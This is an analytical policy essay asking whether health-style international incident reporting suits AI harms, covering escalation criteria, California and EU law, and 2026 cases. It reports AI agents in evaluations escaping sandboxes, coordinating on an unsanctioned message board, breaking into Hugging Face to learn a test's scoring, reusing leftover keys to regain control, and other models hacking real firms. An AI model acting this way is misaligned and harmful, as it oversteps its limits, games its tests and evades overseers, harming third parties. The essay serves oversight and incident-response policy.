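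In public health, more testing finds more cases, but epidemiologists can correct for this by tracking the share of tests that are positive or by taking blood samples from a cross-section of the population. The nearest AI equivalent is an audit. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten major chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites with ties to Russian military intelligence. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Because the auditors choose the questions, the result doesn't depend on who complains, and repeating the audit monthly would give a usable trend. The trend would track what chatbots tell people, but nobody knows how much harm that causes.

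### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to write rules that would work despite such gaps. They started with 27 candidate criteria and kept eight, which an assessor goes through in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Has one of the three immediate triggers occurred: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or loss of control?
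4. Do other recent incidents share its root cause? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
5. Does the harm fall in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Does its spread across borders call for international coordination?
7. Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

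Answering "no" to either of the first two questions ends the process. Answering "yes" to the third, fifth or seventh leads to escalation, which means an international response. The sixth can lead to escalation or to an alert, which offers only information or support, and the eighth can lead only to an alert. None of the eight questions is about whether someone caused the incident on purpose.

The team ran its ten test incidents through these questions, with the following results.

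| Incident | Result | What there was to count |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | One campaign, in several countries |
| Users make sexualised images of real people with Grok, xAI's chatbot | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at peak |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database open | Alert | About 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens |
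| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | About 500,000 at-risk ChatGPT users a week |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | One victim; operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | One plot; role of AI unconfirmed |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets | Discard | A reported 37,000 targets |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | One attack |
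| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign | Escalate | Four linked database records |
| Pravda sites plant false claims for AI models to learn from | Escalate | More than 280 websites |

The figures in the right-hand column have no common unit, so nobody could rank the ten incidents by size or add any two together. An advantage of the criteria is that they don't rely much on such figures. An assessor can answer most of the eight questions without a count, and those answers were enough for the espionage campaign.

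The criteria were poor at measuring the size of a harm. The severity scale sets its upper levels by tangible outcomes and has no good measure of distress, humiliation or dependence, so both the Grok images and the chatbot harms reached only level 3. The scale also doesn't account for who the victims are. Almost 10% of the Grok content that one research group recovered showed minors in sexual activities, but this didn't raise the score. Both incidents escalated because they crossed borders, and Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that the Grok images did meet the criterion once they were counted together. These accounts contradict each other, and if one team can reach two answers about the same incident, two governments could easily disagree as well.

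The military case raises a similar doubt. The paper doesn't propose excluding any domain, but the team discarded this incident because it was military. They estimated that without that exclusion, it would have been the most severe of the ten, and six incidents would have escalated instead of five.

Gomez and colleagues used the exercise and a comparison with existing laws to identify patterns in the rules that make serious incidents easy to miss. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, so they miss a theft of weights until someone uses the stolen model to hurt people. Others treat each incident separately and miss harms that build up from many small ones. A third group relies on legal phrases that nobody can test quickly, such as an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Rules designed around events also miss ongoing harms. (The longer paper presents this last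 pattern as a separate finding, while the shorter one includes it as one of four patterns.) The team chose the ten incidents partly to test awkward cases, so the results are good evidence that these gaps exist but not of how often they matter.

### What the laws count as harm

The claim about confirmed harm depends on Gomez and colleagues' reading of two laws, which is mostly correct. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, as listed in an analysis for the California State Assembly: access to or theft of model weights "that results in death or bodily injury", harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic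 risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control don't have to meet these thresholds, and one injury is enough for them to count.

In one table, Gomez and colleagues list property damage among the outcomes that make a theft of weights reportable, but the Assembly's analysis doesn't. The definition quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has "foundation model" where the Assembly's has "frontier model". These differences may arise because the Act contains two definitions. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, it adds one chapter to California's Business and Professions Code and another to its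 Labor Code. Gomez and colleagues cite the Labor Code, but the duty to report appears to be in the Business and Professions Code. If so, a developer whose stolen model caused only financial losses might not have to report the theft unless the losses were catastrophic.

The EU AI Act sets lower thresholds. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A breach of rights counts without any further injury, but the other categories all require harm. The phrase "confirmed harm" slightly overstates what providers have to know, because under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice a reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough, and for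 a death a suspicion is enough. The Code also covers theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report a theft to the EU even if nobody had been hurt, while California would not require a report until someone was.

Neither law lets anyone add small incidents together. If a developer caused the same minor injury to a million people, each injury would still be too small to report under the Act's definition of a serious incident.

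### Half a million users a week

The Grok and ChatGPT figures come from harms that are closer to standing conditions than to events. A standing condition is a continuing harm that affects many people and has no clear start or end and no single event to report.

Thousands of people made the Grok images without coordinating, and at the peak rate they would have produced about 160,000 in a day. Grok is still the less pure example, because the images came from one feature of one product and surged visibly in January 2026, which gave regulators something to react to. Authorities in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. The ChatGPT figure does not reflect a surge. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users amounts to roughly 500,000 people with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. (Elsewhere Gomez and colleagues give 560,000 for psychosis and mania alone.) The estimate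 describes how people write to a chatbot and is not a count of diagnoses.

Suppose a health official had to apply the Annex 2 test to the ChatGPT figure. This is somewhat plausible, because psychosis is a medical condition and the IHR define disease "irrespective of origin or source".

The official would probably judge the impact serious, because news reports, lawsuits and clinical case reports describe hospitalisations and deaths. But the 500,000 includes people who were ill before they opened ChatGPT and people it may have helped. The official needs to know how many people became ill, or more ill, because of the chatbot, and nobody has that number.

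Whether these signs of psychosis and mania are unusual or unexpected depends on how many of the roughly 700 million users would have shown them in any given week without ChatGPT. Both conditions also occur in people who have never used a chatbot, and there is no comparison group, so any answer would be a guess. Anthropic saw moderate and severe disempowerment become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which hints at a worsening trend, but that is a different measure of another company's product.

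Is there a significant risk of international spread? People use ChatGPT all over the world, so in one sense the harm has already spread. But OpenAI doesn't break its figure down by country, and most of the documented deaths and hospitalisations are in the United States. Nothing passes from one person to the next, so "spread" could only mean that more people were using the product or that the rate was rising, and the official would have to choose between the two.

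One criterion for reporting an outbreak is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The equivalent for software is a government blocking the service, which depends more on that government's politics than on how many people are affected.

The official could answer yes to the questions about impact and spread and notify WHO, but the answers and the notice would be the same the following week. Gomez and colleagues found this problem with their sixth criterion, which a global product with a continuing harm will always meet. If officials escalate such a harm indefinitely, the alert becomes meaningless, but if they stop, they may not notice when the harm gets worse. By the defeat test, these notices would be useless as warnings, even though the harm is important.

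### What the public databases can measure

Outsiders who want numbers on AI incidents mostly use the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Both collect news reports, and neither receives structured reports from developers. Members of the public submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. Its numbering had passed 1,370 by early 2026, but most entries arrive weeks or months after the event. The OECD's monitor processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and picks up an event within one to four days, but it may record a later article about the same event as a new event.

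These collections can show that a kind of failure has happened and provide examples to study. Gomez and colleagues would have struggled to choose their ten incidents without them. A regulator could also search them for earlier failures that resemble a new one, if someone had recorded the right details. In a 2024 review, however, only 214 of more than 750 entries in the AI Incident Database had codes from the main harm classification.

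AI incident databases can't measure how common a harm is, whether it is growing, or which country has more of it. They include what journalists noticed, mostly in English, and the OECD doesn't verify the reports. Severity ratings are also unreliable. When the MIT AI Risk Repository compared ratings by an AI model with ratings by people, the two disagreed 20% of the time. Entries also vary widely in how many people they cover. One record in the AI Incident Database covers psychological harm from chatbots, which involves half a million people a week, and another covers a single programmer whom an agent attacked.

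Compulsory reporting would improve the data. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) examines 21 studies of American reporting systems for drugs, transport and cybersecurity, and warns that voluntary systems tend to miss events even when reporters have legal protection. It proposes requiring core developers to report and letting everyone else do so voluntarily. This would make the developers' reporting rate more stable, but it wouldn't supply a denominator, because a report of a harmful conversation doesn't show how many harmless ones took place.

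### Events that need no count

Defenders of the health model can reasonably reply that the IHR's short list makes a single case of smallpox notifiable, with no growth rate needed. Gomez and colleagues modelled the immediate triggers in their third criterion on that list.

The reply works for part of the problem. One case of smallpox is enough to trigger a notification because WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, so the expected number is zero. A list of such events still depends on a baseline, but nobody has to measure it. The list therefore best suits AI events that should never happen and that someone can recognise when they do.

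Theft of a frontier model's weights comes closest to a countable case. It is a distinct event, even a single theft is unacceptable, and the developer may be able to confirm it from its own logs. The criterion applies only to models that would give "a significant uplift in misuse risk" without their safeguards, which is hard to judge just after a theft. Regulators could avoid this problem by naming the models in advance.

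Help with weapons is harder to define. Chatbots routinely answer chemistry questions, and somebody has to decide when an answer goes beyond a textbook and becomes expert assistance. The team discarded the alleged ricin plot in India, for example, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part and because the accused, a doctor, already knew some toxicology. Yet under their first criterion, assessors should keep doubtful cases provisionally and look for more evidence. That seems the better rule for a weapon of this kind.

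The loss-of-control criterion needs the most work. It applies when the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. Read literally, that covers every model whose weights its developer has published, because other people can run copies that the developer can't switch off. A stricter definition might cover an agent that keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, or one that enters a system without permission. The second condition would have covered the Medicare breach. But if even a fraction of the incidents that OpenAI has disclosed to more than 100 organisations were break-ins, the expected number is well above zero, and a body notified of each one would soon want to know whether the monthly number was rising.

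A short list is still worth having. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting mandatory reporting with a few narrowly defined, severe events and widening it later, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with Sentinel, its drug-safety monitoring programme. They argue that broad criteria produce too many trivial reports, which make real threats harder to find. Their evidence comes from fields where people broadly agree on what counts as a crash or a bad drug reaction, so an AI list would probably need more revision in its early years. A short list also won't help with standing conditions, and the Grok images matched none of the three triggers.

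### Adding up small incidents

Financial regulators have a method for counting many small harms together that AI regulators could borrow. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures. A failure is major if it affects a critical service and passes certain thresholds, which include more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in costs. Each month, firms must also check whether smaller failures in the past six months had the same apparent root cause. If those failures would have met the test together, they count as one major incident. For example, if the same faulty update caused four failures that each affected 30,000 different clients, they would pass the client threshold together, though none would alone.

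Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule in their fourth criterion, with shorter windows. They would group incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, if they occur within about 30 days. The window is about 60 days for incidents with a similar setting or group of users, and about 90 days when different models develop the same bad behaviour.

A developer can apply the 30-day rule to its own products. The other two usually require a body that can see several companies' incidents, and none exists yet. Even access to every developer's data would not have been enough for the Russian influence campaign, because intelligence analysts and journalists made the connection. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, some related incident will nearly always have happened in the past month, so under the 30-day rule the cluster stays open and becomes a standing condition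 again.

### Watching for an abnormal change

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, where an abnormal change in the rate of harm triggers an alert, not the harm's existence. Banks lose money to fraud every day, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate only when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Disease surveillance does much the same with malaria in the DRC, where a clinic doesn't send an urgent report about every fever but should send one if there are far more than usual for the season. The health model's "above expected levels" rule therefore suits this kind of harm, but AI regulators lack expected levels to compare against.

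Before a regulator could set tolerances, such as a 20% rise that lasts four weeks, developers would have to agree on categories, so that OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" measured the same thing. They would then have to measure continuously, since both companies have so far published one-off studies. Gomez and Machado list choosing acceptable baselines, and deciding what change should trigger escalation, among the next steps for harms of this kind.

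The amount of data needed is large but within a big developer's reach. At a rate of 0.07%, a weekly sample of 100,000 users would include about 70 who showed signs of distress. A real rise of 20% would increase that to 84, but chance alone would produce 84 or more in about one week in eighteen, or roughly three false alarms a year. In a sample of 1.5 million, the same rise would increase the expected number from 1,050 to 1,260, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. A small country with only 100,000 users can't enlarge its sample and would have to rely on regional or global figures.

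The automated classifiers that developers use to find these users matter as much as the sample, because a classifier's mistakes can easily outnumber the true cases of a rare condition. A rate of 0.07% means 700 people in a million users. If an updated classifier wrongly flagged two more users in every 10,000, it would add 200 people and raise the rate by 29%, exceeding a 20% tolerance even though nobody's mental health had changed. Developers would therefore have to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as laboratories do when they change a test.

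Regulators would also need the number of users. If ChatGPT's user base doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, an alarm based on the rate would not go off, even though another half a million people would be showing signs of distress each week. Breakdowns by country and age would also help. A figure for all users might hide a rise among teenagers, which OpenAI could report separately because it already estimates its users' ages for safety purposes.

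The companies hold all of this data and at present decide for themselves what rate is acceptable. A company that supplies the numerator, the denominator and the classifier can hide an inconvenient rise, so someone independent would have to check the method. Gomez and Machado suggest combining aggregated data from several providers as a first step, which would not require a full data-sharing system or handing over conversations.

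The main objection to tolerances is that they make the current level of harm look normal. If regulators had taken the first ChatGPT estimate as their baseline, half a million people a week would have become the expected number, and if they kept updating the baseline, a slow rise could have stayed within tolerance for years. They could guard against this by fixing the baseline at a particular date and also setting a ceiling. A steady harm above the ceiling would then go to the regulators who deal with unsafe products, and it would trigger an alert only if it suddenly got worse.

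## Can a 24-hour notice keep up with network speed?

Weekly monitoring suits harms that build up slowly. Other AI incidents could be over before an official opens the first report. In those cases, a one-day deadline borrowed from public health might achieve nothing, which is presumably why Truby wants countries to exchange information within minutes.

### What a day's delay costs

Something that doubles every T grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay D. Suppose cases of a disease double every three days, as they do early in some respiratory epidemics. In 24 hours, 100 cases become 126. Over the full 72 hours that the IHR allow for assessment and notice, they become 200. An earlier warning would help, but health workers still face much the same task.

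Now suppose a program copies itself from computer to computer, and the number of copies doubles every hour. After 24 hours, one copy has become about 16.8 million (2^24). After 72 hours, the formula gives more than four sextillion (2^72). To limit growth before notice to 26%, as in the disease example, somebody would have to give notice within 20 minutes.

The formula holds only at the start, because there aren't four sextillion computers. Each new copy needs an uninfected machine, and as the program spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that already have it. The usual model is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number infected, K is the number that can be infected, and r is the initial growth rate (about 0.69 divided by T). While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and N doubles about once every T. When half the targets are infected, each copy makes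 new copies at half its original rate.

Running out of targets limits the damage, but it doesn't help the person sending the warning. With 100,000 vulnerable computers and infections doubling every hour at first, the program would infect half of them in about 17 hours and 90% in about 20. By the 24-hour deadline, it would have infected more than 99%.

### The worm that took ten minutes

Some computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help, have spread much faster than a 24-hour notice allows for. The best-measured extreme case is Slammer, which attacked computers running Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in just over two minutes.

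Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found at least 75,000 infected machines in *Inside the Slammer Worm* and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Its growth slowed after about three minutes, partly because its copies competed for the same network capacity. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

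Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic. This eased the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. A notice sent within 24 hours, or even within 15 minutes, would have been too late to contain it.

A 24-hour notice could still have helped with the clean-up. Moore and colleagues note that a better-designed worm might have gone dormant on all those machines after ten minutes, and that defenders would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack. Worms can also return. Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001 and re-emerged on 1 August. A notice on 20 July would have been too late for the first wave but twelve days ahead of the second.

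The best time to warn people about Slammer was before its release. A researcher had found the underlying flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had published a fix, but many owners had not installed it by January 2003. A warning about a weakness can therefore come in time even when the attack itself spreads too fast for a warning to help.

An AI model can't copy itself nearly this fast. Slammer was 376 bytes, whereas the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy then needs specialised hardware to run. But an AI model could write or release a worm as small as Slammer.

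### Four kinds of spread

People use the word "spread" for several different processes, and only some of them resemble infection.

Stolen model weights spread like a leaked document. The thief may sell one copy or post the file for everyone, so the number of copies depends on who wants one and has no natural doubling time. A notice sent a day later can't recover the file, but it may still be worth sending because the thief needs time to find hardware and work out what to do with the model. Governments and other companies could use that time to prepare.

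Self-replication, in which an AI system installs a copy of itself on another machine and that copy does the same, is much closer to infection. Anthropic found no self-replication in the three incidents disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But in one of them, a model that believed it was in a simulation published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the site's security software automatically removed it. Only the software spread, not the model that wrote it, and the spread ended before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

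Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another. The best measurements come from the OpenAI tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents in those tests worked together. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) One agent started a message board that the agents were not supposed to have. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Five days later about 1,200 had taken part, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

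If "a few hours" means four, the early growth from one agent to 50 implies a doubling time of about 43 minutes, close to Code Red's. Later growth was much slower and came partly from OpenAI launching new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. In epidemiological terms, only part of the population was susceptible. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined were at most about 6% of them, and those that went looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

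The comparison with infection is still loose. The agents found the board for themselves on a system they all used, so they were more like people drinking from the same contaminated well than people catching a cold from each other. They also all belonged to one company, so the figures don't show how quickly a behaviour would pass between agents with different owners on the open internet.

A flaw in a widely used model is present wherever people use the model from the day of release, like a fault in a batch of medicine, so it doesn't need to spread. A 24-hour notice can work well here, because once one user finds the flaw, everyone else can be warned, and the developer can often fix the model for all users at once. But if somebody learns to exploit the flaw first, the time left depends on how quickly the exploit circulates.

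### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

The first alert that might have led OpenAI to stop its agents came two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in a hacking test on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. The staff took the system offline and tightened the controls, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

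Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose model it was.

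OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to more unexpected agent activity on its own systems, which it did not yet connect with the attack. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source and told Hugging Face the same day. It made this public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.

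The full accounts came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI published 37 pages, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, and their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. The evidence for when OpenAI's staff saw alerts, and how they interpreted them, therefore comes mainly from the company itself.

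OpenAI told the victim on 20 July and the public the next day, so a duty to give notice within 24 hours of assessing an event would not have made it any faster from that point. The duty could have helped earlier if an internal near miss had been enough to trigger it. A notice sent within a day of the 5 July discovery would have come about five days before the attack. It could not have named Hugging Face as the target, but it would have given an outside expert a reason to question the decision to resume testing.

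The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery also left time for further harm. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain control of internal systems. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents on 16 July, it would have had three days to remove that material. The original break-in came three days after the agents reached the internet, so even a 24-hour notice could have arrived in time if anyone had seen what was happening on 8 July.

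### Months without noticing

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin reviewing old test records on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. The tests had used systems run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and around the end of the month Irregular alerted Google to three similar break-ins by a Gemini model, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

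Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Until then, it had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* lists Meta among the developers that had already disclosed a similar incident, but gives no date for it. The table adds the Hugging Face attack for comparison.

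| Developer | Incident | Developer knew | Victims told | Public disclosure | Incident to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| Google | May | End of July | No date given | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| Meta | No date given | No date given | No date given | Before 18 September | Unknown |
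| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days from the start |

Google stayed publicly silent for seven weeks but told the three victims and the US federal authorities, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, so the silence was not necessarily a failure to notify. A system modelled on the IHR would also keep early notices confidential, so how soon Google contacted the victims matters more than when it told the public. Google argued that the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real and had done no harm. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied in Anews' account that models were still exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks. If a warning system left out harmless cases, its users would lose the chance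 to learn from them.

In all these incidents, slow detection was a bigger problem than fast spread. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to learn of its earliest incident, then only six more to tell the public. Google took two to three months to find out. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. As in the Medicare case, a deadline that starts at assessment can't shorten the time before detection.

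Much of Anthropic's delay seems to have come from nobody looking. Once the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs, it saw the first signs the same day and had identified all three incidents a day later. Earlier notice might also have prevented some of the later break-ins. Both Anthropic's and Google's models had internet access by mistake in tests run by the same firm, Irregular, which described Google's case as matching the earlier ones. If someone had spotted the April incident within a few days and told Irregular, it could have corrected the fault before Google's tests in May.

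However, these cases may give a misleading picture of how long incidents take to notice. Some stayed hidden for months partly because they did little visible damage, and a destructive incident would be hard to miss. Administrators noticed Slammer quickly because it clogged their networks, and the most aggressive of the 2026 attacks had the shortest delay because the victim spotted it. If an incident is fast and easy to notice, the speed of spread could well be the main problem, as it was with Slammer in 2003, and one that was fast and hard to notice would be worse than anything in the table.

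### Switching off a hosted model

Developers have one large advantage over health ministries. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer controls or rents, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can shut down every copy. That may end the incident, whereas a health ministry can only slow an outbreak. The number of copies also matters much less than the number of patients, since one instruction can stop a thousand copies.

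OpenAI took nine days to shut down the model behind the Hugging Face attack. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and by 23 July had reports that every task using that family of models had stopped. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, but staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown should have been easy, because the model was an internal prototype with no customers. A developer can stop only the copies it knows about, so in an emergency it needs an accurate list of what is running and where.

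Switching off a popular product would be a much harder decision. Hospitals and businesses may depend on it, and the developer would immediately lose revenue. The developer might wait for more evidence, as a government might if it expected travel bans. Narrower measures, such as suspending particular accounts or removing an agent's internet access, would often be enough. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, but no customers lost a service because these were tests.

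A shutdown also doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as stealing data and passwords. The agents that regained control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left behind. A notice therefore needs to list what the agents took and what they left, much as an outbreak report might list contaminated goods.

The advantage disappears when other people have copies of the weights, because someone stole them or the developer published them. When Hugging Face sent its first notice, it couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. The recipient's next step depends on which it is. One call to the right developer could stop an attack that uses a hosted model, but if the model is open-weight, potential victims have to protect themselves. When the reporter doesn't know, an international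 body could ask each frontier developer to check its own logs. Such a request on 16 July might have led OpenAI to its own agents sooner.

Copies of a model outside its developer's control can also help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A rule banning open models because of the danger of copied weights would have removed this option.

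### Staged notices and automatic exchange

Cyber-security rules balance speed and accuracy by splitting a report into stages. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cyber-security law, an organisation must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours. A final report is due a month after the notification. The early warning can be very short. It must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected, but not what caused the incident.

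An AI version would also need to tolerate incomplete first reports. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described access to limited internal datasets and credentials. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customer content, and on 30 July the company corrected its account of the outside parties involved. Dubach thinks the first notice was as certain as it should have been.

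OpenAI's understanding of the motive also needed revising. Its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) said the models broke in to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. The difference matters a lot to researchers trying to prevent a repeat, but it hardly affects which passwords a company should change.

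METR expects a full investigation into an incident's causes to take weeks or months, but thinks narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In an AI emergency, the first message could identify the model, if known, and explain whether it is still running, who can stop it and what other organisations should look for. The motives and training history can wait for a later report. Those who report incidents would also need to be free to withdraw an early warning without penalty, or their lawyers would hold it back until it was safe to send.

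Even a very short form takes time to write and read. To exchange information faster, security teams share indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder such as network addresses, account names and digital fingerprints of files. These are machine-readable, so a recipient's software can immediately search its own records and block any match. Producing them is also getting faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to extract indicators from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

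OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing traces of this kind. They might have made it four days earlier if Hugging Face had sent the traces to a shared feed when it announced the attack, and OpenAI had automatically checked the feed against its own records. Hugging Face couldn't have circulated working passwords, but it could have shared fingerprints of them. This would have worked only if OpenAI was already keeping and searching the right records.

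The IHR rely on people in the National Focal Points and their counterparts inside WHO. Human judgement makes sense for decisions like closing a border or shutting down a popular service, but it is too slow for a worm. Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against fast worms had to detect and respond automatically. Software removed Anthropic's malicious package without waiting for a notice.

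Automatic blocking can do damage. Slammer was unusually easy to block because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that few people needed. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have caused more disruption than the worm. OpenAI's agents passed data through public services, including text-sharing and screenshot websites, so blocking those services would mostly have affected innocent users. A false entry in a trusted feed could also make thousands of organisations block the same harmless service at once.

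Software could therefore make narrow, easily reversed changes on its own, such as disabling a stolen password, while people decide whether to cut off a widely used service. Against an attack as fast as Slammer, even an automatic feed would help only organisations that had connected their defences to it beforehand.

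## What changes when someone causes the incident on purpose?

The Slammer worm spread so quickly because somebody designed it to. Outbreaks are rarely deliberate, but a government can't always rule that out. The states that negotiated the current International Health Regulations (IHR) spent more than a year arguing about what to do when a government suspects a deliberate outbreak. People cause many AI incidents on purpose, so anyone who copies the IHR for AI will face the same argument early on.

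### The article that disappeared

The older rules covered natural outbreaks of cholera, plague and yellow fever. In *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (2005), Fidler, a law professor who had also analysed a draft for WHO, follows the attempt to widen them. The first full draft, from January 2004, contained a separate article on suspected intentional releases. A state with evidence that someone had intentionally released a biological, chemical or radiological agent on its territory would have had to give WHO the relevant health information, materials and samples.

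According to WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004), governments wanted more discussion before the rules covered deliberate releases, because other international bodies already dealt with chemical and nuclear events. Several also warned that a criminal investigation or national security might limit what they could share.

The chair of the negotiations tried to address the second concern in January 2005. The chair's draft, in WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), required a state to share information and samples only in a way "consistent with its national and international security and law enforcement requirements". The chair put the whole article in square brackets to show that it needed more discussion.

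According to Fidler, the United States wanted the article, while Brazil and Iran wanted it deleted. Some feared that it would entangle WHO in disputes over weapons of mass destruction and damage its main public health work. Ten South American countries also asked for its deletion. They thought it was unnecessary because the regulations would already cover a deliberate release that posed an international risk.

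In May 2005 the negotiators dropped the article and every other mention of intentional release. The final Article 7 requires a state to give WHO all relevant public health information about an unexpected or unusual event, "irrespective of origin or source". Unlike the chair's draft, it makes no exception for security or police work, but it doesn't require samples either. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "health measure", which in January had meant any procedure to prevent the spread of disease. The final text adds that it "does not include law enforcement or security measures". On its face this limits only what WHO can recommend, so a government could hardly cite it as a reason not to report.

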